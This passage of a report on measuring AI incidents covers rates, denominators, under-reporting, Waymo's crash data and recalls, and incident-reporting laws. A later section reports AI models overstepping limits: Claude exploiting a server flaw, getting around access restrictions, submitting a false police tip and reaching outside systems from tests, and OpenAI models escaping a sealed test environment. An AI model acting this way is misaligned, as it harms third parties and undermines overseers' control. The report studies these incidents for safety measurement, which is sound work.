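Incident and cancellation figures are more useful together than separately. Suppose the companies in one industry start 1,000 AI projects and drop 300 for business reasons. Of the remaining 700, one in five (140) has a dangerous flaw. Release review stops half of the flawed projects and none of the safe ones, so the companies deploy 630 systems, 70 of them flawed. Each system handles 10,000 tasks a year, and each flawed one causes one incident that runtime controls and human oversight fail to stop. The table shows the result of changing one thing at a time.

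| What changes | Cancellation rate | Incidents | Incidents per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 70 | 11.1 |
| Review weakens and stops a quarter of flawed projects | 33.5% | 105 | 15.8 |
| Review tightens and stops three quarters | 40.5% | 35 | 5.9 |
| Runtime controls miss twice as much | 37% | 140 | 22.2 |
| Business value falls and companies drop 40% for business reasons | 46% | 60 | 11.1 |
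| Two in five projects have a dangerous flaw | 44% | 140 | 25.0 |

A falling cancellation rate with a rising incident rate is the most informative combination, because weaker review is the only single change in the table that produces it. If incidents rise while cancellations stay level, weaker review is an unlikely cause, because it would have reduced cancellations. The investigator still can't tell whether the cause is weaker runtime controls, weaker human oversight or more attacks, since any of these could raise incidents without affecting which projects companies release.

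When both figures rise, the cause remains unclear. In the table's last row, the safeguards have not changed, but companies are attempting more dangerous projects, so reviewers stop more of them and also miss more. Failing runtime controls could produce the same pattern if companies withdraw systems after incidents, because those withdrawals also count as cancellations. The table leaves out such withdrawals, but they can be numerous. Energy companies, for example, decommissioned 9 per cent of initiatives after deployment.

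More cancellations with fewer incidents can result from tighter release review or from a fall in business value. The fall in business value reduces incidents from 70 to 60 because fewer systems are running. The last column helps distinguish the two causes, since tighter review lowers the rate of incidents per million tasks, while the loss of business value leaves it at 11.1.

All of this assumes that only one thing has changed. Suppose instead that enthusiasm for AI reduces the share of projects dropped for business reasons from 30 to about 26 per cent, while runtime controls start to miss 42 per cent more. The industry then has a cancellation rate of 33.5 per cent and 105 incidents, or 15.8 per million tasks. Weaker review would produce the same figures, but in this case review is as effective as before.

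A year's incidents and cancellations may also come from different projects. A system that passes a careless review in December causes its incidents the following year, when the company may already have hired better reviewers who cancel more projects. Both totals would then rise, and someone comparing them might blame the new reviewers. Tracking each year's projects from start to finish avoids this mistake but requires waiting for the incidents.

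### The projects that survive

A project can't cause an incident after a company cancels it, so cancellations and incidents are competing risks. Deployed systems are therefore a selected group, and their record can be a poor guide to all the projects that companies started.

In the first row of the table, 70 of the 1,000 projects, or 7 per cent, cause an incident. Among the 630 deployed systems, the share is 11 per cent. If the companies had deployed all 1,000, the 200 flawed ones would each have caused an incident, and the share would have been 20 per cent. A regulator can use the 7 per cent figure to estimate how much harm to expect from the projects that companies start under present practice. Working out how much danger cancellation prevents requires the 20 per cent figure, which can't be obtained from the incident records of deployed systems.

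An analyst who leaves out the cancelled projects and reports 11 per cent as the risk of AI projects in general assumes that the cancelled ones were no worse than the rest. In the example, this is true of the 300 projects that companies dropped for business reasons, a fifth of which were flawed, as in the whole group, but not of the 70 that reviewers stopped, all of which were flawed. In reality, it may not be true of business cancellations either, because a flawed agent often disappoints its users before anyone recognises that it is dangerous.

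Cancellations can reverse a comparison of two companies' safeguards. Suppose each company starts 100 projects, 20 of them high-risk. With good runtime controls, a high-risk system causes five incidents a year and a low-risk one causes 0.1. The first company has good controls and deploys everything, so it has 108 incidents a year, or 1.08 per system. The second company's controls miss twice as much, so each of its systems causes twice as many incidents, but it cancels 18 of the high-risk projects because insuring them would cost too much. It has 36 incidents a year from 82 systems, or 0.44 per system, which makes it look more than twice as safe as the first company even though its controls are worse.

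Cancellations can also raise the incident rate without any safeguard getting worse. If managers drop mainly small, low-stakes projects because these save too little money, the average remaining system is more dangerous. To tell whether cancellations raised or lowered the rate, an investigator needs to know what the dropped projects would have done and why the company dropped them. A company could learn part of this by keeping its dropped agents and running them on the same test cases as the agents it released.

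## Turning incident counts into rates

The payments company logs every payment its agents make, so it can divide its incidents by its tasks. Regulators who follow AI incidents across a whole industry usually can't, because nobody publishes how much people use most AI systems. They have only a count, which depends on three things:

recorded incidents = volume of use × incident rate × reporting probability

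The reporting probability is the chance that an incident is recorded. Worse safeguards would raise the incident rate, but the count can rise without a change in the rate.

Suppose an industry's recorded incidents double from 100 one year to 200 the next, while reporting stays the same. If its systems handled 10 million tasks in both years, the incident rate doubled from 10 to 20 per million tasks. If they handled 20 million tasks in the second year, the rate stayed at 10, and if they handled 40 million, it halved to 5.

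In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) considers the lack of data on how much AI systems are used the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. According to Santoro, reported harms could double because systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved or deployment has doubled.

Adoption figures don't provide the denominator needed for a rate. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but to calculate a rate of discrimination, a regulator would need the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced, which neither employers nor vendors have to report. For deepfakes, it isn't even clear whether the denominator should be the number of fake files people make, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which one could do damage.

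### Three denominators for one set of harms

Health care is Santoro's hardest case. Hospitals already record adverse events, but no major regulator has set out how to turn those counts into rates. Santoro discusses three possible denominators:

- **Model outputs.** This counts every prediction, risk score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds, and current record systems can't trace a patient's harm back to one of them.
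- **AI-assisted decisions.** This counts each documented case in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Most electronic health records don't mark these cases, though better logging could fix that.
- **Patient encounters involving AI.** This is the easiest number to estimate, but it treats an encounter in which AI played a trivial part the same as one in which it drove the diagnosis.

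A hypothetical hospital uses software that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns clinicians when the risk is high. In the second year, the hospital admits more patients, has the software recalculate each patient's risk twice as often, and raises the warning threshold because staff complained of too many warnings.

| | First year | Second year |
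|---|---|---|
| Patients harmed after an error by the software | 20 | 30 |
| Model outputs | 2,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Patient encounters | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Harms per million outputs | 10 | 5 |
| Harms per 10,000 decisions | 5 | 7.5 |
| Harms per 10,000 encounters | 10 | 10 |

If the hospital divides incidents by outputs, the software looks twice as reliable, and the hospital may praise the release review that approved it. If it divides by decisions, human oversight looks 50 per cent worse, and it may send its clinicians for retraining. If it divides by encounters, nothing appears to have changed.

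All three rates are calculated correctly, but the first fell only because the hospital recalculated more often, and the second rose only because clinicians now receive fewer warnings per patient. The rate per encounter best shows whether patients are in more danger, although it measures all the layers together. Some harmed patients may never have triggered a warning. Clinicians had no chance to catch those errors, so the errors don't belong in a rate meant to judge clinicians.

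Santoro adds that even a well-measured rate of harm per AI-assisted decision wouldn't show that AI caused the harm. Some of the harmed patients would have done badly anyway, and estimating how many requires comparing them with patients who received unassisted care.

### A method borrowed from disease surveillance

Epidemiologists often have to judge whether a disease is spreading without knowing how many people have it or have been exposed to it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* adapts their approach for AI, comparing two periods using whatever public data exists.

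The analyst first writes a precise question that names the people or systems at risk, what exposes them to harm, the event to count and the period. The analyst then estimates the total harm and the volume of use separately for each period. An authoritative source such as crash filings is best. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

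Finally, the analyst compares the trend in use with the trend in harm per use. A harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use is steady or growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use is not. If use is shrinking, the harm is "concentrating" when harm per use rises and "receding" when it falls. A trend is easier to estimate than a level because a source that misses the same share of incidents every year still gives the right ratio between years.

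One worked example concerns Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The events counted are conversations in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, so most are bad responses with no known injury.

Raw counts were little help because the apparent growth from 2024 to 2025 ranged from threefold to more than five-thousandfold, depending on the source and the counting rule. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Adding up the people or conversations in each entry gave two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Almost all of that increase came from two entries about general patterns, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but removing duplicates and general stories left one case in 2024 and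 three in 2025.

The framework's own estimate starts from OpenAI's report that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to all American chatbot users gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's published figures for how often its models responded badly in difficult conversations of this kind, the analysts assumed that 60 per cent of responses were bad until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent after that. These rates give 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

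Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 while use tripled, so the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent. The framework classes this as mitigating. In a simulation that allowed for errors of up to a factor of 2 in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the use estimates, the result was "mitigating" 59 per cent of the time, "escalating" 10 per cent, and unclassifiable otherwise.

The conclusion depends heavily on OpenAI's figures about its own models. The analysts calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed share of bad responses, so they assumed the fall in that share rather than measuring it. They also applied the same fall to every other chatbot, although OpenAI's share of users was shrinking and some companion chatbots popular with teenagers are designed to agree with their users. If those products improved more slowly, the true rate fell by less than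 the analysts calculated.

The word "mitigating" also doesn't identify which safeguard was responsible. OpenAI's figures are more informative because they are broken down by model version, and the bad responses became rarer with each new version. That suggests the improvement came from changes in the model rather than from something else, such as more human monitoring.

The method has more trouble with deliberate attacks. It couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

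### When the mix of uses changes

Even an accurate rate with a sensible denominator can rise while every use of a system becomes safer. Suppose the payments company's agents handle 10 million payments in each of two years, some to suppliers the company has paid before and some to new ones. Payments to new suppliers are riskier because the company has no history to check them against.

| Type of payment | Payments, first year | Incidents per million, first year | Payments, second year | Incidents per million, second year |
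|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known suppliers | 9 million | 5 | 6 million | 4 |
| New suppliers | 1 million | 55 | 4 million | 44 |

The company has 45 + 55 = 100 incidents in the first year and 24 + 176 = 200 in the second. Its overall incident rate doubles from 10 to 20 per million payments, although the rate for each kind of payment falls by 20 per cent. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the agents make four times as many of the riskier payments in the second year.

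Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. They standardise the rates by calculating what each country's death rate would be if both had the same age structure. The payments company can likewise apply its second-year rates to its first-year mix, which gives 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 44 = 8 incidents per million. This is 20 per cent below the first year's 10, as expected.

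A manager who saw only the total might blame the clerks or the runtime controls and spend money repairing them. But the mix changed because someone decided to let the agents pay many more new suppliers. If release review approved that expansion without considering the extra risk, it may be the layer to examine. The standardised rate wouldn't show this, because it removes the effect of the expansion.

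### Waymo's crash rate

Santoro regards self-driving cars as the one area of AI that mostly avoids the denominator problem, because American companies must report crashes, and miles driven are easy to measure. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is an example of how useful a good denominator can be.

Waymo has published an analysis of the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. The analysis includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

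Much of the work went into making Waymo's crash rate comparable with the human one. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark but only 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be misleading. Waymo therefore standardises the human rate by weighting it according to where its own cars drive. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with human crashes would have understated the human rate by about 40%.

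The analysis can't adjust for some factors, such as time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data doesn't include when people drove. Such gaps seem unlikely to explain an 82 per cent difference.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found fewer crashes, over an earlier period and about 50 million driverless miles. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four areas, but more than human drivers in Austin. IIHS also had crash reports from Waymo's competitors Cruise and Zoox, but it couldn't calculate their crash rates because it had mileage figures only for Waymo. Santoro's good case therefore applies only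 to Waymo.

Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes overall than human drivers would have had, but the reduction varied widely by type of crash. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers, a reduction of only 48 per cent. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human total. An engineer deciding what to improve next would learn more from this breakdown than from the overall figure.

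A cumulative rate also rises slowly when safety gets worse. Waymo pools all its software versions because smaller groups would contain too few crashes to compare reliably. If a new version had twice the usual injury rate for 10 million miles, the cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69.

### The freeway closures

On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

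Nobody could have predicted this from the 82 per cent figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars had driven too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. It also counts only crashes, and Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the events the DMV cited. By this report's definition, those events are closer to near misses than to incidents, although a safeguard may not have been what prevented the harm.

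Separating events by type had revealed the weakness months earlier. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones that spring. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

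Even if the analysis had included freeways and someone had been injured in each of the thirteen entries, the rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.72 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo would still have had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

The type of event was enough to identify the danger, but Waymo had to investigate further to find the cause. It concluded that its software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Besides updating the driving software, the company improved how it identifies planned closures in advance and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

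The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three happened after Waymo updated its software again on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 19 November the company filed a new recall covering closed freeway lanes and a second for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Each covered 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November Waymo still had no final fix for the closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways.

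The June repair could have made each encounter with a closure much safer, even though the number of entries fell only from 13 in the spring to 11 in the autumn, each over about six weeks. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so its cars may have passed far more closures in the autumn. Calculating the rate of entries per closure would require the number of closures the cars encountered, which neither recall provides.

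The DMV didn't need that number to act. It cited repeated entries into zones where people were working, and ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes it as saying these happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Without the volume of use, an incident count can't show whether a weakness is growing or shrinking, but even a few events of the same type after a repair show that the weakness is still there.

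## Which incidents get reported

Waymo must report its crashes to the American government, so few of them go uncounted. Most other AI systems have no such duty, and the public hears of an incident only if someone notices it and decides to tell. With the volume of use held constant, the count is:

recorded incidents = true incidents × reporting probability

A count of 50 reported incidents could mean that 100 occurred with a reporting probability of one half, or 1,000 with a reporting probability of one in twenty. Counts from two years can be compared if the reporting probability stays the same, but some safeguards change it.

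### When better monitoring raises the count

Suppose the payments company had 100 incidents last year and noticed only 30. In the other 70, an agent overpaid a supplier who kept quiet. This year the company buys software that compares every payment with the supplier's contract and shows the clerks any mismatch. The clerks stop more bad payments before the money leaves, and they also find more of the ones that got through, because the software keeps checking afterward.

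| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 80 |
| Reporting probability | 30% | 60% |
| Recorded incidents | 30 | 48 |

Harm has fallen by a fifth, but the count of reported incidents has risen by 60 per cent. A manager who sees only the count will think that human oversight has worsened, and may cancel the software. The count would then drop back to 30 while the true number of incidents rose to 100, so cancelling would appear to have reduced harm when it had increased it.

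For the count to fall too, the reporting probability would have had to stay below 37.5 per cent (30 ÷ 80), which is unlikely with a tool designed to notice problems. Repairs to other layers don't raise the reporting probability in this way. If the company had prevented the same 20 incidents by lowering its payment limit, the probability would have stayed at 30 per cent and the count would have fallen from 30 to 24. The two repairs are equally useful, but judging by the counts, the company would probably credit the runtime controls and blame the clerks.

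Serious incidents offer a partial check, because people notice large losses whatever software they have. Suppose recorded large losses fell from 10 last year to 8 this year, while recorded small ones doubled from 20 to 40. That would suggest that the company is finding more bad payments rather than making more. But a change from 10 to 8 could easily be chance, so a company with few large losses might need several years of data to be sure.

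### How public databases gather cases

An incident enters a public database only if someone notices the harm, realises that an AI system was involved and makes the incident public, and the database then includes it. If the chances of these four steps were 60, 50, 20 and 50 per cent, the database would contain 3 per cent of all incidents. If companies became twice as likely to disclose incidents, the number of recorded incidents would double.

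The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, most of them news stories, and its editors decide which to accept. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) uses a case numbered 1375, which gives a rough idea of the database's size. The OECD's monitor uses software to search the news for AI harms and group stories about the same event. Its raw totals need cleaning, as the example of chatbots and suicide showed.

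Both collections depend on what journalists find out and consider worth printing. Journalists are likely to report a deepfake of a politician, but an agent's overpayments to a supplier may be known only to the accounts department. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the database still constantly refines its criteria for accepting cases. Editors' changes to these criteria may therefore account for part of any change in the database's yearly totals.

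Companies could fill many of these gaps. McGregor had hoped that they and governments would build and share their own incident collections, but concludes that after eight years this hasn't happened as intended. The main obstacle for companies is liability. Engineers need a frank written account of how a product hurt someone to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff's lawyer would ask for that same account in court. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

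McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. That could well make products safer, but it wouldn't add to the public count. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because they already have accepted ways of sharing security data. A government that did this would soon have much better records of attacks than of ordinary malfunctions, so any comparison of the two totals would need to account for that difference.

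### Estimating what both lists missed

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. Later they catch a second batch, and the share of marked fish in it is roughly the share of the lake's fish they marked. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, with lists of patients to estimate how many cases of a disease are missing from their registers.

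It can also be applied to incident databases. Suppose one database lists 100 incidents for a year and another lists 80, with 20 in common. The first database has found 20 of the second one's 80 incidents, or 25 per cent. If it has also found 25 per cent of all incidents, the total is:

100 × 80 ÷ 20 = 400

The two lists contain 160 different incidents, so an estimated total of 400 leaves 240 on neither list. The estimate is rough because only 20 incidents appear on both lists, and chance alone leaves a range of about 260 to 510 for the total.

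The method can also help explain trends. If the lists grow to 200 and 160 incidents the next year, with 80 in common, the estimated total is 200 × 160 ÷ 80, which is again 400. The first database now contains 50 per cent of incidents, up from 25, and better coverage explains the whole increase.

This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. That assumption fails when both databases rely on the news. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and the press covered 400. Each database independently picks up some of those 400, giving the same 100, 80 and 20 as before. The estimate of 400 is then correct for incidents the press covered but far too low for the total of 1,000.

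Famous cases lower the estimate further. Suppose 50 of the 400 incidents were front-page news and each database contains 30 of those, with 18 in common. Of the other 350, the first database contains 70 and the second 50, with 10 in common. The databases still contain 100 and 80 incidents, but they now share 28, so the estimate drops to 286.

Other errors push the estimate up. If one database names the company and the other names only the victim, an analyst may not realise that two entries describe the same event. Missing four of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 400 to 500. A difference in coverage would also raise the estimate, for example if one database specialised in cyberattacks and the other in chatbots.

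The lists can't show how serious the problem is. They give three counts (incidents on only the first list, on only the second and on both), but the analyst has four unknowns: the total, the coverage of each list and the strength of the connection between the lists. The total is therefore not identifiable without an assumption about that connection. A third list would help to measure connections between pairs of lists, but if it also came from the news, it would still omit the 600 incidents that no journalist covered. A list from another source, such as insurance claims or the complaints that companies already collect, would help more than another news database.

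### Stimulated reporting

Drug regulators have decades of experience with voluntary reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients. Most side effects go unreported. When a regulator issues a warning or television covers a drug, people begin to report symptoms they would previously have ignored. Drug-safety researchers call this stimulated reporting.

In an extreme case from New Zealand, the national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of side effects from Eltroxin, a thyroid hormone tablet, in about 30 years. In 2007 the manufacturer changed the tablet's appearance and inactive ingredients but kept the same hormone. After heavy media coverage, the centre received more than 1,400 reports in about 18 months, roughly 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate. Some patients may have felt worse because they expected to, so a greater tendency to report may not explain the whole increase,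 but it would be unreasonable to conclude that the tablets had become 2,000 times as dangerous.

Regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so analysts compare the share of each drug's reports that concern a particular side effect. Suppose 20 of a drug's 1,000 reports concern liver damage, or 2 per cent, the same as for similar drugs. After a warning about the liver, doctors become three times as likely to report liver damage and no more likely to report anything else. The drug now has 60 liver reports out of 1,040, or 5.8 per cent, and appears almost three times as dangerous to the liver as its competitors. Comparing shares cancels out a general rise in reporting, but not one limited to a single drug and side effect.

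The same thing could happen with safeguards. After an agent with excessive permissions deletes a database and the case is widely publicised, engineers elsewhere will check permissions first when something goes wrong, and more of them will report what they find. The share of reported incidents involving permissions would rise even if permissions were as tight as before.

Dates can help separate the two explanations. If an increase starts before the publicity, the publicity didn't cause it. If many of the new reports concern old events, people are probably searching harder. Analysts should therefore count incidents both by the date they happened and by the date someone reported them. Counts by date of occurrence tend to make the most recent months look safer than they were, because people haven't yet found all the incidents from those months.

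### A test of the criteria for escalation

A company that notices an incident and wants to be honest still has to decide whether it is the kind that authorities need to hear about. Gomez and colleagues examined how well that decision can be made with written criteria. They designed a flowchart with eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on reporting rules in public health, finance and other fields. The first three are whether AI was a cause, whether the subject is excluded, and whether the event is so dangerous that authorities should know before any harm occurs. The other five are earlier incidents with the same root cause, severity, spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses.

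The researchers applied the flowchart to ten cases, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time. They then changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change. Five cases came out as "escalate", meaning they needed international coordination. Two came out as "alert", which calls for sharing information, and three as "discard".

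The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent. They worked less well for harm that accumulates. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, below the level that triggers escalation. The flowchart flagged the case only because it lets analysts group incidents with a shared cause. According to Gomez and colleagues, neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 has a working provision for grouping incidents, whereas the EU's rules on digital failures in finance require companies to combine related ones.

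Another gap is that most triggers in the two laws require harm, which the developer may not see. A developer may find that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon, or that someone has stolen the model, but the damage would happen elsewhere. Other people might see the damage without knowing what led to it, so neither side may have enough information to report. In public health, by contrast, countries must report a single case of smallpox immediately.

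Some thresholds are also hard to apply. One EU trigger is "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which developers would need to translate into something they can observe in their own data. California defines a catastrophe much more clearly, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but a breach that harmed 10,000 users less severely would not qualify.

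Continuous harms are the hardest to report as incidents. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 people a week show possible signs of a mental health emergency, such as psychosis or mania, when they use ChatGPT. Treating this as a reportable incident would mean reporting constantly, but excluding it would mean the authorities never hear of it. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers measure such harm continuously and report abnormal increases, as banks do with fraud losses. This would be an improvement, but it has the same problem as the clerks' software. A developer that got better at detecting distressed users would see an increase and have to report it, while one that let its detection get worse would not.

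According to the researchers, these blind spots exist because a trigger can work only if someone has defined the harm it refers to, and that definition is useful only if someone has the data to apply it. Better triggers alone therefore won't help much.

Ten cases can't show what share of incidents the laws miss, and other assessors might have classified some cases differently. The paper is also unclear about whether the images and the psychological harm reached severity level 4. It reports that both were escalated on severity, which requires level 4, but also that neither reached that level in any single category when measured against the scale's numerical descriptions.

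The most interesting case for anyone trying to find a failed safeguard is one the flowchart discards because AI didn't cause the harm. OpenAI's internal systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. If the allegation is true, human oversight failed after the software had flagged the conversations. A database built on these criteria would leave out this kind of failure.

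### What the laws require

Legal duties could make incidents more likely to be reported, but McGregor notes that the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious cases. The EU AI Act, one of the four main sets of rules, covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers of the most advanced models can meet their separate duties under the Act. SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York also apply to these developers.

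| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts |
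| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 for the underlying duties; enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm; theft or loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
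| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. The duty to report serious incidents applies only to high-risk systems, so the delay in effect postpones it too.

Only the code of practice directly requires the information that would identify a failed layer. Companies that follow it must provide a root cause analysis that describes what the model produced, what contributed to that output, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to investigate and take corrective action, but not to name the safeguard that failed. Before informing the authorities, providers also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of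 the causes.

The two American laws require much less. A report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description. California also requires developers to state whether the incident involved their internal use of a model. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents, anonymized and aggregated.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or establishes that one has occurred, so they pressure companies to report known incidents quickly but not to look for incidents.

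### The false police tip

Anthropic spent much of the summer and autumn of 2026 looking for unintended actions by its Claude models. Its October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes things Claude did on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and submitted sensitive forms when it shouldn't have. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

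On the night of 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false witness's tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police form while inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but didn't rule out submitting forms. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after Claude sent it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

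The police had the tip all along. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's records, marked as spam, after Anthropic told them about it. Two organisations had a record of the event for ten weeks, and neither would have included it in a count of incidents.

OpenAI revealed in July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that this disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents of its own, which makes its findings an example of stimulated reporting. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts afterwards. A company that reviews 1 per cent of its transcripts has a 1 per cent chance of seeing an incident that appears in only one of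 them.

Anthropic found more incidents as it searched more transcripts. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced on 30 July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it noticed that the scan had missed some. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

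A chart by date of announcement would show a sudden rise in incidents between July and September, although at least one of the four happened in January. The total also depends on whose findings it includes. The four don't include a separate incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Claude. Counting incidents with a shared cause as one might reduce the four to one, since all of them happened in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration error had left the internet connected.

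Dividing by the number of transcripts doesn't make the counts comparable. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is less than 0.01 per million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower because that search included huge numbers of transcripts in which such an incident was never likely, not because Claude had become that much safer.

Anthropic could identify the weak safeguard from the cases themselves, but not from any of these totals. It concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It said it should also have set explicit limits in the model's instructions, checked that the environment was sealed, and monitored the tests as they ran with tools that could intervene.

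The false tip probably wouldn't have triggered a report under any of the four sets of rules, because nobody was hurt and Claude wasn't deceiving its developer. Even if a 15-day deadline like California's had applied, the 72 days that the tip went unnoticed wouldn't have counted, because the period would have started when Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. It would have ended on 13 October, six days after Anthropic told the police.

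## Comparing organisations with and without a safeguard

Comparing organisations that have a safeguard with those that lack it looks more promising than counting total incidents, because the total wouldn't show which safeguard to repair even if companies reported every incident. If a safeguard stops many dangerous events, organisations without it should have more incidents.

The best-known figures of this kind come from IBM's annual study of data breaches, which the research firm Ponemon Institute carries out. The latest edition covers 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). About one in five reported an attack on their own AI models or applications, which the study calls an AI-related breach. Of those, 92 per cent lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The figure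 in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was 97 per cent.

Access controls are runtime controls that limit who can use an AI system and what they can do with it. IBM treats their absence as a cause of breaches, writing in 2025 that ungoverned systems are "more likely to be breached". Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes IBM's newer report as attributing incidents to "basic enforcement gaps". ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) notes that IBM sells identity and access products, which is a reason to check the inference.

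### Why 92 per cent proves nothing alone

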